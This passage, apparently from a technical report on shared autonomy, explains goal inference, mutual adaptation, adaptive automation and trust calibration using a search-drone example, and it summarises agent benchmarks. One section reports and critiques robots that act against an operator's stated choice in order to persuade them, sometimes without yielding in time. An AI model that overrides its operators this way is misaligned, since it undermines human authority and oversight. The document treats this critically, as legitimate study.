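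The mathematics assumes that the person's goal "does not change during execution", and the feeding experiment made the same assumption. Participants said aloud which piece of food they wanted before they began to steer, so the results don't show how the method would perform if someone changed their mind partway through.

### How the belief locks in

The arithmetic suggests it would cope badly. Suppose an operator who wants the ridge is twice as likely to nudge north as one who wants the valley, and half as likely to nudge south. Each nudge then favours one area by 2 to 1, which is weaker evidence than the 4 to 1 in the earlier examples. The belief starts out evenly split, and the operator nudges north ten times. Each nudge doubles the odds on the ridge, so they reach 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, a belief of 0.999.

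Then the ranger reports the sighting in the valley, and the operator starts nudging south. Each nudge halves the odds in favour of the ridge, so it takes ten to get back to even and an eleventh to make the valley more likely. With the rewards used earlier, the drone asks a question whenever its belief in the likelier area is below 0.9. It would therefore continue towards the ridge without asking until the seventh southward nudge, and would fly to the valley without asking only after the fourteenth.

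The delay also grows with the length of the task. An operator who has steered north a hundred times would need a hundred contrary nudges to bring the estimate back to even odds. The error comes from assuming that the objective is fixed, not from Bayes' rule. If the objective were fixed, equal numbers of nudges each way would leave it unclear which objective the operator had.

### Allowing for a switch

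The usual remedy is to use a model that allows the person's goal to change. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) describes an established one, a hidden Markov model, in which the goal is a hidden state with a fixed probability of changing at each step.

Suppose the drone's software allows a 5% chance of a switch before each nudge. It first moves 5% of the probability on each area across to the other:

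belief in ridge before the nudge = 0.95 × old belief in ridge + 0.05 × old belief in valley

It then applies Bayes' rule as usual. If the belief in the ridge is 0.95, the first step lowers it to 0.905, and another nudge north brings it back to 0.95. The belief levels off there however many times the operator nudges north. If the operator then starts nudging south, the belief in the ridge falls to 0.83, then 0.66, then 0.47, so after three nudges the valley is more likely than the ridge.

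| Chance of a switch before each nudge | Belief in the ridge after ten nudges north | Contrary nudges before the drone asks | Contrary nudges before the valley is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.999 | 7 | 11 |
| 1% | 0.989 | 3 | 6 |
| 5% | 0.950 | 1 | 3 |

Allowing for a switch also causes more false alarms. In this model, an operator who wants the ridge still nudges south a third of the time. If the software assumes a fixed objective, the chance that these stray nudges ever bring the belief back to even after those ten nudges north is only 1 in 1,024. With a 5% chance of a switch, three stray nudges in a row are enough to make the software favour the valley, and this happens about once every 39 nudges on average. A single stray nudge is enough to trigger a question, so the drone would question the operator at least a third of the time, and the operator would soon stop reading the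 questions.

A 5% rate is also unrealistically high if the operator nudges the stick once a second, because it implies a change of mind every 20 seconds on average. Designers could instead use a low rate most of the time and raise it when a change is more likely, such as after a radio call or when the drone finishes searching an area. Fisac and colleagues' planner discounts old evidence about β for a similar reason.

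### Irreversible steps and delay

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the drone does next. If the drone turns its camera south by mistake, it can turn the camera back. Flying to the valley and back uses battery that the drone can't recover during the search. Other steps can't be undone at all, such as dropping the drone's only emergency pack. Suppose dropping the pack in the right area is worth 10 points and dropping it in the wrong one loses 40. Asking first is worth 9, as before. Dropping the pack without asking is worth 50 × belief − 40, which reaches 9 only at a belief of 0.98.

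Under the fixed-objective assumption, the drone's belief passes 0.98 after six nudges north, and it drops the pack. With a 5% chance of a switch, the belief never rises above about 0.95, so the drone always asks first. The limit on its confidence was a nuisance for routine steering, but here it has a useful effect, and nobody had to write a special rule about emergency packs. (Confirming new orders is also a design rule in its own right.)

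The longer the software takes to detect a change of objective, the farther the drone flies the wrong way. If the drone flies at 10 metres per second and the operator nudges once a second, waiting for eleven contrary nudges means flying about 110 metres the wrong way, compared with 30 metres for three. A slow video link also makes the change harder to detect. With a two-second delay, the operator sees the drone about 20 metres behind its true position, and may nudge two or three more times because the first nudge seems to have had no effect. Software that treats each nudge as independent will count these repeats separately, although they are really one piece of evidence. It should compare each nudge with what the operator could see at the time.

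A new order can also arrive before the drone has carried out earlier ones. If it has stored a list of points to visit on the ridge, changing its belief about the objective won't redirect it until the software clears that list.

### Controls that cannot express the change

Even a well-designed robot belief about the operator's goal is no use if the operator cannot communicate a change. Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020) met this problem in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* while trying to make robot arms easier to steer. An arm may have seven joints, while a joystick moves in only two directions. They trained a neural network on demonstrations to translate joystick inputs into complex arm movements, and made the meaning of each input depend on the robot's confidence. Early in the task, left and right might choose between two coffee cups. Once the robot was confident about the cup, the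 same inputs would choose between gripping it from the top and from the side.

This works well until the person wants the other cup. By then, moving the joystick left or right only chooses how to grip the first cup, so the person can't use it to select the other one.

The robot's assistance adds a second obstacle, because the arm's movement combines the person's commands with the software's estimate of what would help. The search drone would have the same problem. Suppose its software gives equal weight to the operator and to its own assistance, which pulls towards each area in proportion to the belief in that area. At a belief of 0.999 in the ridge, the assistance pulls north with a strength of 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998. If the operator pushes south with the maximum strength of 1, the two almost cancel out, and the drone hovers without requesting clarification.

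Jeon and colleagues addressed the first obstacle by adding a second reward to the network's training. The original training rewarded the network only for reproducing the demonstrations accurately. The new reward is for entropy, which here measures how evenly the available joystick inputs are spread across the goals. A network that leaves only one goal reachable scores badly, so training pushes it to keep some input for each goal, even when the robot is confident about the goal.

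In tests, simulated people moved towards the wrong cup for a set number of steps and then tried to reach the other one. Those who switched late could escape from the wrong cup only with the entropy reward. The reward also helped simulated beginners, who press the wrong way at first and need to undo their mistakes.

The simulated people steered almost perfectly after changing their minds, but real people might steer less well when working against a robot arm. Jeon and colleagues also had ten students prepare food with a real arm, but that study did not test changes of mind. The work is six years old, but the problem it identified applies to any interface whose controls change meaning as the machine's confidence increases.

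### Objectives missing from the list

All these methods choose from a list of goals drawn up in advance. A drone whose list contains only the ridge and the valley can switch between them, but if the operator decides to search a quarry, the software will interpret their nudges as unusual commands to search the ridge or the valley.

Jeon and colleagues tested a partial solution for a new coffee cup by having the robot reuse the movements it had learned for a familiar one. Its error was about 11% of the distance between the two cups. Without this adjustment, it reached for the old cup. But the software still needed to know that the new cup was a possible goal. Similarly, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* that methods that learn to infer intentions from data often struggle with intentions absent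 from their training data.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to keep rewriting the list of possible goals. Their method is a particle filter, which tracks something hidden by keeping a set of guesses ("particles") and adjusting the weight on each. Here, each particle is one possible goal, such as opening the oven. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the software does the following.

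1. It converts the camera image into a short description of the scene. Several copies of the language model then propose goals, taking into account which ones the person has already completed or rejected.
2. The software merges proposals that mean the same thing and drops those that came up only once. Goals that came up more often start with more weight.
3. It compares the person's joystick movements, averaged over one second, with the movements that each goal would require. Bayes' rule updates the weights, but no weight can exceed 0.95.
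4. If one goal's weight rises above 0.8, the arm starts to help. The final movement is 90% the person's command and 10% the software's.
5. If the person's movements point away from every goal on the list, the software stops helping and the language model uses this information in its next round of proposals.

The 0.95 limit serves the same purpose as the drone's allowance for a switch. At 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1. If each contrary input halves them, it takes five to bring the weight below one half, compared with three for the drone that allowed a 5% chance of a switch. But the arm stops helping once the weight falls below 0.8, which takes only three inputs. Since the software contributes just 10% of the movement, the person can also override it at any time, which avoids the stalemate that left the drone hovering. However, the arm also gives less help when the software is right.

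Twelve people did a range of tabletop tasks with the new system, the joystick alone, and two other recent systems, SAPS and CASPER. In scenes that Fu and colleagues had prepared the systems for, the new system succeeded more often than SAPS and CASPER and took less time. It was about as fast and successful as the joystick alone, but people spent less of the time steering. Eleven of the twelve liked it best, and the other preferred the joystick alone. Participants complained that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

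In an unfamiliar scene, the new method had a 100% success rate on the third attempt, after the software had learned from the person's first two. The success rate for SAPS was about 67%. But people repeated this scene only with the new method, so some of the improvement may have come from their own practice.

The study also tested a fairly mild change, in which the likely goals shifted as the task progressed, as when somebody opens an oven and then wants to put food in it. Fu and colleagues do not describe a test in which participants abandoned one goal halfway through for another. The design should handle such a switch better than a fixed list would, but the study doesn't show how much better.

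### Interrupting an agent on the web

A software agent usually receives its objective in words, so the user can state the change. This removes much of the guesswork about nudges, but the agent still has to figure out which parts of its earlier work the change affects.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a test of how agents respond when a user changes the request mid-task. Its 165 tasks run on working copies of websites, including an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. A language model rewrote each task as an incomplete or mistaken request plus a later message that completes or corrects it, and the researchers checked that the agent could not get the correct answer without that message. The agent starts work on the first request and receives the message 60% of the way through.

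Each message is an addition, a revision or a retraction. An addition supplies a missing detail, a revision corrects a wrong one, and a retraction removes a requirement that the user no longer wants. The first two roughly match the added constraint and the correction in the drone search. The main measure is the percentage of tasks in which the agent satisfies the final request. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the six models, and the counts that Zou and colleagues report give it the following success rates.

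| Type of message | With the message | Without the message |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 55% | 13% |
| Revision | 54% | 2% |
| Retraction | 52% | 30% |

The right-hand column shows how compatible the original plan was with the final request. An agent that does not receive a revision almost always fails, because it is working from false information. Missing a retraction often does not prevent success, since a result that meets an unnecessary requirement may still be correct.

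The other models did worse. With additions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 44% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38%, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 30%, a Qwen3 model in about 27% and Mistral Large 3 in about 22%. The paper's text and tables name different versions of the Qwen model. The scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do, because newer models have superseded at least three of the six. By September 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and DeepSeek had reached version 4.1.

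Most successful agents adapted within about ten actions of the message. Agents that succeeded both with and without an addition took about the same number of actions in each case, which suggests that they built on their earlier work instead of starting again. The main overhead of an addition was the extra text that the model generated while working out what to do. This overhead was largest when the agent went on to fail.

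In the most instructive failure, the user asked an agent to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the journey should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent appeared to process the new message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" box, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the box and recalculated both routes. The drone could fail in the same way if it acknowledged an order to search the valley but kept following its stored route along the ridge.

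Some other results are harder to interpret. When the researchers split the missing information across several messages, Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 21% after one message to 42% after three. This is mainly because the agent had more of the information it needed, and doesn't mean that interruptions help. DeepSeek's rate fell slightly between the second message and the third, from 21.2% to 20.6%. Zou and colleagues attribute this to later updates interfering with earlier ones, but the difference is a single task. They also report that stronger models do better with late interruptions and weaker ones do worse. But in the table behind this claim, three of Haiku's four rows are identical to DeepSeek's, so the finding needs checking.

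The comparison runs in InterruptBench also never received the missing information. A better comparison would give the agent the full request at the start, which would show how many failures come from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the task. Because every message in the benchmark is genuine and necessary, it does not penalize an agent that accepts every change without question. It measures how well agents respond to real changes but not how well they ignore mistaken ones.

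### New goals in customer service

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests a bigger change, in which the user moves on to a new goal. Its 315 tasks simulate conversations with an agent that works for a bank, an airline or a shop. For example, a customer asks the bank to unlock a card and then wants to dispute a payment. Another language model plays the customer, with one of five personalities, from polite and patient to suspicious. It changes the goal after four turns on the same subject, after the agent has helped with something, or when the agent asks whether the customer needs anything else.

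The benchmark has four main measures. The first, the success score, gives partial credit for taking the right actions (45%), following the rules for good service (30%) and passing on the right information (25%). The second checks whether the agent's requests to the company's computer systems are valid. The third, the redundancy rate, is the share of those requests that needlessly repeat recent ones. The fourth counts how many turns the agent takes to acknowledge a new goal, to start work on it and to achieve it. An agent has "recovered" from a change if it acknowledges the new goal and does not hand the customer over to a human, even if it never achieves the goal. A high recovery rate may therefore include many unfinished tasks.

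The table gives the results for the newly written airline and shop tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Success score | Recovery rate | Redundancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 59.5% | 92.2% | 13.5% |
| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.9% | 79.2% | 24.1% |
| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 48.6% | 14.5% |
| Shop | GPT-4o | 50.7% | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| Shop | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.6% | 89.5% | 65.4% |
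| Shop | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3% | 53.5% | 66.5% |

All three models were ageing when the benchmark appeared, and their developers have since replaced them. The differences between the measures are more informative than the ranking. In the airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged more of the changes than Claude but had a lower success score. In the shop tasks, the two had almost the same recovery rate, but Claude's success score was 29 percentage points higher.

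Rana and colleagues identify three common failures. In one, the agent responds to the change late. For example, a customer asks to do something else first, and the agent goes on listing transactions for another two turns. This resembles the drone's lock-in, although a language model has no explicit odds that a designer could inspect or cap. In another failure, the agent repeats a request it has just made, such as looking up the same account twice in a row.

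The third failure is asking for too much confirmation. In the shop tasks, GPT-4o scored only 11% for passing on the right information, which Rana and colleagues attribute to repeated requests to confirm steps that were already complete. The drone that allowed for a 5% chance of a switch had a similar problem, because it asked about every stray nudge. Confirmation is worth the delay before an irreversible step, such as cancelling a booking, but it can't prevent a mistake once the step is finished.

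The simulated customers often announce that they are changing the subject, and the new goal usually follows the old one without contradicting it. Rana and colleagues leave unannounced changes and conflicting goals to future work.

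## How do operator and machine adapt to each other?

An operator's goal can change because of a ranger's radio call or because of what the drone does. If the drone keeps heading for the valley while the operator nudges it towards the ridge, the operator may conclude that it has detected something and go along with it. Meanwhile, the drone's software may be changing its plan to suit the operator. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* calls this co-adaptation, in which at least two parties working together change their behaviour or mental models at the same time.

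### Why mutual adaptation is hard to learn from

When only one side adapts, it learns about a partner that doesn't change. Strouse and colleagues created this condition in their *Overcooked* experiments by freezing the training partners, but no one can stop an operator from adapting. Suppose an operator prefers to search ridges first, while the drone's software prioritises valleys. After a week of correcting it, the operator gives up. The software now has days of flights without corrections, which look like agreement. It becomes more confident about valleys, the operator has even less reason to resist, and the new data no longer contain the preference the software was supposed to learn.

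Adapting too readily causes a different problem, because both partners may switch plans at once and still disagree. Suppose that after each disagreement, the operator and the drone each switch to the other's plan with probability p, independently. They agree next time only if exactly one of them switches, which has probability 2p(1 − p) and is never more than one half. At p = 1 the probability is zero, because they swap plans every time. If the drone always gave way and the operator never did, they would agree after one step.

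Researchers also struggle to tell whether the operator or the machine caused an improvement. *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* tested a robot that adjusted its movements so that people could predict them more easily. But people might have just got used to the robot, so the experiment included a second robot that never adapted and always moved in a straight line. Any improvement with that robot had to come from the people. One group started with the adaptive robot, and the other used it second.

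Most such experiments are short, but *Becoming Team Members* argues that people become predictable to a robot through repeated work together, first by adjusting to each other, often without noticing, and then by talking about what they have changed. When an operator first works with a drone during an emergency, the two have much less opportunity to adapt in this way.

### The bounded-memory adaptation model

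The goal-switching model in the previous section gave the operator's objective a fixed chance of changing before each nudge. In the bounded-memory adaptation model, that chance depends on what the machine does. Nikolaidis and colleagues introduced this model in 2016 for a person and a robot carrying a table together. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) extended it to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick.

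In the model, each side follows a strategy at any moment, such as "search the ridge" or "search the valley". The person has "bounded memory", which means they judge the machine's strategy only from its last few actions. If the two strategies differ, the person switches to the machine's strategy with probability α (alpha), which is the person's adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. At α = 0 the person never switches, and at α = 1 they switch as soon as they recognise the disagreement.

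Operators have to recognise which route the machine is taking before they can adapt to it. When the drone flies due east, between the ridge and the valley, the operator can't tell which one it is heading for. If the operator thinks the two are equally likely, an operator with an adaptability of 0.6 has only a 0.3 chance of switching to the valley. A machine that doesn't make its disagreement clear is therefore less likely to persuade its operator, and it also learns little about how adaptable the operator is.

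The software cannot observe the operator's adaptability, so it keeps a belief about it and updates this belief with Bayes' rule. Nikolaidis and colleagues allowed five possible values. The table starts with all five equally likely and shows how one clear disagreement changes the belief.

| Adaptability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
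| After the operator refuses | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After the operator switches | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The rest of the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner can observe the arm's position and recent movements but not the person's adaptability or current goal. It infers the goal from the person's joystick input, much as other shared autonomy systems do. It then picks the movement with the best expected result, which may mean guiding the person towards the machine's strategy or complying with theirs.

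If a person and a robot carrying a table push it in opposite directions, it doesn't move, so a robot rewarded only for finishing the job still has a reason to give way to a stubborn partner. A joystick doesn't physically resist a robot arm in this way, so an arm that maximised task performance alone would ignore the joystick and always go to the goal it rated best. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore subtracted points for every step on which the arm appeared to follow a different strategy from the person's. The arm gives way to stubborn people only because a designer chose to penalise disagreement, and the size of that penalty determines how long it takes to do so.

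### When persuading is worth the risk

Suppose the drone has picked up a faint heat source in the valley. Searching the valley first is worth 10 points, and searching the ridge first, as the operator prefers, is worth 7. The drone can comply, or it can turn towards the valley and see whether the operator accepts this. If the operator refuses, the drone turns back to the ridge, and the failed attempt subtracts 4 points for delay and irritation.

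- Comply: 7
- Try to persuade: 10α + (7 − 4)(1 − α) = 3 + 7α

Persuading is better when 3 + 7α is more than 7, so adaptability must exceed 4/7, or about 0.57. In general, the threshold is the loss from failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from success. If a failed attempt lost only 1 point, the threshold would fall to 0.25.

With the starting belief in the table, average adaptability is 0.5, so trying to persuade the operator is worth 6.5 and the drone should comply. But a drone that always complies never learns whether its operator would have switched. Suppose the same choice will come up in a second search, and the operator will again start out preferring the ridge. If the drone tries to persuade the first time and the operator switches, average adaptability rises to 0.75, and trying again is worth 8.25. If the operator refuses, the drone complies the second time and gets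 7. The two searches together are worth 6.5 + 7.625 = 14.125 on average, slightly more than the 14 from complying twice. So it can make sense to risk a disagreement early, when the drone still has plenty of work ahead in which to use what it learns.

This calculation treats adaptability as a fixed trait, as Nikolaidis and colleagues do within a task. But an operator will probably be harder to persuade after the drone has led them on a useless detour. A fuller version would let adaptability change with the operator's trust, which some machines also model.

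People may also change their strategy because they learn something about the machine. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a robot that has no information about where one of the bins on a table is. When it reaches for the nearest bottle, it can push that bin into another one and knock it off the table, along with any cups the person has put inside. A person who has seen this happen can move the bin out of the way next time. The person adapts because they know the robot's limitations, and a single probability of giving way doesn't represent that knowledge.

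### The table-clearing experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the joystick version with 51 people, who used a robot arm to clear two bottles from a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted the arm to pick up first, and the researchers then defined the other bottle as the better choice. The planner scored the better bottle at 11 points and the person's choice at 10, and subtracted 0.32 for each step of disagreement. Three steps of obvious disagreement cancelled almost all of the better bottle's 1-point advantage.

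Everyone did the task three times with one version of the robot.

| Version | People | What the arm did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18 | Always went to the better bottle | Highest score, lowest trust |
| Mutual adaptation | 16 | Guided adaptable people and complied with stubborn ones | 12 people switched to the better bottle at least once, 9 of them in the final trial |
| One-way adaptation | 17 | Followed the person's preference | 2 people switched |

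Mutual adaptation scored significantly higher than one-way adaptation and significantly lower than the fixed version. People trusted the mutually adapting robot significantly more than the fixed one (p = 0.010), giving it an average of 3.94 on a five-point scale, and rated it a better collaborator. Trust was slightly higher with one-way adaptation, but not significantly. With about 16 people in each group, this result doesn't rule out that guiding people reduces trust.

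The trust result is more informative than the scores. The fixed robot got the highest possible score by definition, and the other scores only measure how often people ended up with the bottle they had not chosen. Neither bottle was better, and nobody had a private reason to prefer one, so the experiment shows that a robot arm can change people's choices but not that the new choices are good. People's low trust in the fixed robot may partly reflect surprise. The researchers told people in the two adaptive conditions that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they do not report giving this warning to people with the fixed robot.

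*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same general pattern in table carrying and in social navigation, where a robot and a person have to get past each other. Teams performed better when the robot and the person adapted to each other than when the robot simply adapted to the person, and trust ratings were similar.

### Adaptive and adaptable automation

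Operator and machine can also adapt by changing who does which task. In adaptive automation, the machine reallocates tasks, for instance when it detects signs that the operator is overloaded, while in adaptable automation the operator reallocates them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) groups both under "flexible autonomy", in which the level of automation for each function can change over time.

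Suppose the operator is flying the drone by hand while scanning its camera images, and three radio calls arrive at once. An adaptive system might take over the scanning, while an adaptable one would wait for the operator to press a button. Waiting leaves the choice to the operator but requires a decision when they have the least attention to spare. The adaptive system removes the need for that decision, but an operator who does not notice the change may assume a task is being done when it is not, or repeat work the system is already doing.

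Adaptive automation, like other forms of mutual adaptation, has a feedback problem. When the machine takes over the scanning, the operator's workload falls, which removes the reason for the takeover. With a single workload threshold, the software might hand the task straight back and take it again a few seconds later. Designers can avoid this by setting separate thresholds for overload and underload.

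The choice of trigger also matters. The machine can react to an event (such as an alarm), the operator's state (such as a rising heart rate) or a drop in performance. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which automation triggered by poor performance sometimes increased people's workload, fatigue and anxiety. This is understandable, since the machine steps in just after the operator has made a mistake. Under high stress, people with adaptable automation used more active strategies and were more confident, but one experiment found no clear benefit for either kind of automation on the main task.

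Recent studies don't consistently favor automatic or operator-controlled adaptation either. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025) had 27 people assemble gearboxes with a robot. The robot adjusted its speed automatically to the person's distance from it, changed speed when the person pressed a button, or kept a constant speed. People with the automatic version worked fastest and felt more absorbed in the task. Those with the buttons felt more autonomous but found the work more demanding. Both groups reported a better experience than people whose robot worked at a constant speed. Because there were so few participants, the researchers treat these findings as hypotheses for further work.

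*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) examines a compromise in which the machine suggests a change and the operator decides whether to accept it. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four jobs at once on a simple simulator: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. The software estimated their workload and chose the job whose automation would relieve them most. In some sessions it took over that job itself, and in others it recommended the automation and left the aviator to switch it on. The researchers also varied how much the display showed about what the automation was doing and why.

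Aviators understood the situation better when they made the switch themselves (p < 0.001). They also trusted the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking on jobs it was already doing. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more detailed displays increased workload and reduced understanding. The researchers recommend voluntary handovers with simple displays, and suggest showing details in selected phases or on request.

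The workload estimate came from a model of how hard each of 192 task combinations should be, not from physiological measurements of the aviators. The software also had advance information about events in the scenario, so it could forecast workload five seconds ahead. A system that had to infer overload from a pilot's pulse or gaze would make more mistakes. Voluntary handovers would then probably become more valuable because the pilot could reject a bad suggestion, but they would fail if the pilot were unconscious and could not accept a handover that was needed.

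Letting operators choose how much detail to display may add little benefit. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose the level of transparency gave no further improvement over a fixed setting.

### Delegation by plays

One drawback of adaptable automation is that reallocating tasks one at a time takes a lot of work. A sports captain can direct a team faster by calling the name of a play that everyone knows. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes Playbook, an interface that lets an operator direct automation in the same way.

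Miller's example is a play called "Overfly target", which sends an aircraft past a target to take images. The play is made up of smaller tasks, such as getting airborne and flying to the target, and the flight to the target is made up of waypoints. The operator can call the whole play and let the software work out the details, call one of the smaller tasks, or set each waypoint by hand. Similarly, the search drone's operator could say "search the valley" when busy and draw the exact route when there is more time.

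According to Miller, a supervisor who delegates a task decides how large it is, which resources the subordinate may use, and how much authority the subordinate has to make decisions. He lists seven levels of authority, from full (act without reporting) to none. The levels can differ within a single play, as in this version for the drone.

| Part of "search the valley" | Level of authority | What the drone may do |
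|---|---|---|
| Fly to the valley | Full | Choose a route and fly it without reporting |
| Sweep the valley floor | Override | Start the sweep and continue unless the operator steps in |
| Descend for a closer look | Approval | Plan the descent and wait for a "yes" |
| Drop the emergency pack | Recommend | Suggest a place and leave the decision to the operator |

This is more precise than giving the whole drone a single level of automation, and the operator can change it between searches. Miller acknowledges override authority works only if the operator can step in quickly enough and without destabilising the system. He also says existing versions of Playbook had largely kept the level of authority constant, so the full scheme was still a proposal.

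The evidence for plays themselves is older. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments with a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against a team of equal size, using automated plays, waypoints set by hand, or both. As the title indicates, the flexible interface improved performance. But a game with known rules is a favourable setting because designers can work out useful plays in advance. If the walker might be in a quarry and nobody has written a play for quarries, the operator has to choose a play that fits badly or go back to setting waypoints by hand during an emergency.

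### Does persuasion weaken the operator's authority?

If an operator says "ridge first" and the drone turns towards the valley to test whether the operator will give in, the drone is disobeying an order, at least for a while. Critics could fairly object that this weakens the operator's authority even if the drone eventually complies. Estimating adaptability makes the objection stronger, because the software pushes the operators it rates as most adaptable, who are not necessarily the ones who are wrong.

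Nikolaidis and colleagues reply that the machine complies with anyone who insists, and that strict obedience causes problems too. A person may steer a robot arm into an unstable grip or stack a heavy object on a fragile one. Most operators would also want a human searcher to speak up after spotting heat in the valley.

That reply depends on the machine giving way in time, and it does not always do so. In simulations of the table-clearing task, even users with an adaptability of zero sometimes ended up with the robot's preferred bottle. They had begun by steering straight ahead, which revealed nothing about their goal. By the time the software inferred that they would not adapt, the arm was so close to its preferred bottle that it carried on.

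The reply also assumes that the machine ranks the strategies correctly. The model treats an operator's refusal as evidence of low adaptability, but never as evidence that the operator has information the machine lacks. The drone could allow for its own errors by using a probability q that its ranking of the two areas is correct. If the ranking is wrong, the ridge is worth 10 and the valley 7. The adaptability needed to justify persuasion then becomes 4 / (6q + 1). At q = 1 this is the original 0.57. It rises to about 0.69 at q = 0.8 and reaches 1 at q = 0.5, so a drone that cannot tell which area is better should not try to persuade the operator.

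Another improvement would be for the robot to persuade people openly, in words. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared three approaches in an online version of the table-carrying task with 151 people. The robot's preferred direction gave its sensors a clear view of the door, but the starting position made the other direction look quicker. When the robot could only push in its preferred direction, 60% of people switched to it. When it could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% switched, although the difference was not statistically significant. When it could tell people which way to turn the table, everyone switched, and their trust ratings were equivalent to those of people whose robot could only push.

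Some participants disliked the robot's claim to know best. One wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up, removing "I think" from the sentence raised the share who switched to 90%, but the difference was again not statistically significant. Some people still did not believe the statement, which gave them no reason they could check. "There is a heat source in the valley" would be easier to judge, since the operator could look at the image.

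The result for direct commands is both good and bad for the operator's authority. Telling the operator what to do is more open than pushing, and it evidently works. But if every participant follows a robot's instruction, the experiment gives little assurance that they would have resisted a bad one. These participants were clicking buttons in an online task and knew nothing relevant that the robot did not, whereas an operator who has just spoken to the walker's family may know something the robot doesn't.

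The drone can better protect that operator's authority by proposing the turn before making it. In Miller's terms, it would have authority to recommend the valley but not to turn towards it. It would report the heat source and keep flying to the ridge until the operator answered. This is also the better choice on the earlier numbers. If asking lowers the score by 1 point whatever the answer, it is worthwhile when the operator's chance of agreeing is above about 0.33, whereas turning first and waiting for a reaction requires a chance above 0.57.

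## When do operators trust the machine too much or too little?

A drone that proposes a turn and waits for an answer leaves the decision to the operator, which helps only if the operator can tell good proposals from bad ones. An operator who accepts every heat source the drone reports will send rescuers to rocks that happen to be warm, while one who ignores every report gets no benefit from the thermal camera.

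### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) connects trust to reliance through four steps from social psychology. The operator's beliefs about the machine produce trust, trust produces an intention, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. For example, an operator might notice that the drone rarely misses a warm body (belief), feel comfortable leaving the camera to it (trust) and decide to switch on automatic detection (intention), but never do so because of repeated radio calls.

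Circumstances can also make operators rely on a machine without trusting it. An operator with three radio calls waiting may let the drone search the ridge alone because nobody else is free to watch it. A designer who looked only at the flight log would probably mistake this for trust in the drone.

Lee and See identify three kinds of information that support trust: performance (what the machine does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on only one of these can be fragile. An operator who has seen a thermal camera work well on cold nights, but doesn't know that it relies on the temperature difference between a body and the ground, won't expect it to do worse on a hot afternoon, when that difference is smaller.

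### Calibrated trust

Lee and See describe two kinds of poorly calibrated trust. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. But a machine's capabilities vary with the situation, so a single level of trust can match its average capability and still be wrong in every situation. Suppose the search area is half open hillside and half woodland, and the drone and the operator classify heat sources with the following accuracy.

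| Who classifies the heat source | Open hillside | Woodland | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| The operator | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| The drone in the open, the operator in the woods | 90% | 70% | 80% |

An operator who expects the drone to be right 75% of the time has the correct average, but trusts it too little on the open hillside and too much in the woods. If the operator always follows the drone, the pair is right 75% of the time. If the operator follows it only on the hillside and uses their own judgment in the woods, the pair is right 80% of the time, which neither could achieve alone.

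Lee and See call this property specificity. With high functional specificity, the operator judges each part of the machine separately, and may trust its navigation but not its detection of people. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as conditions change. They also describe resolution, which is how strongly trust responds to differences in capability. An operator whose confidence falls only from 76% on the hillside to 74% in the woods has poor resolution, and will probably keep following the drone in both places.

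### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley supplied the usual names for the resulting behaviour. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is rejecting it when it would have helped. (They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without enough thought for the people who have to work with the result.)

Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, however, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

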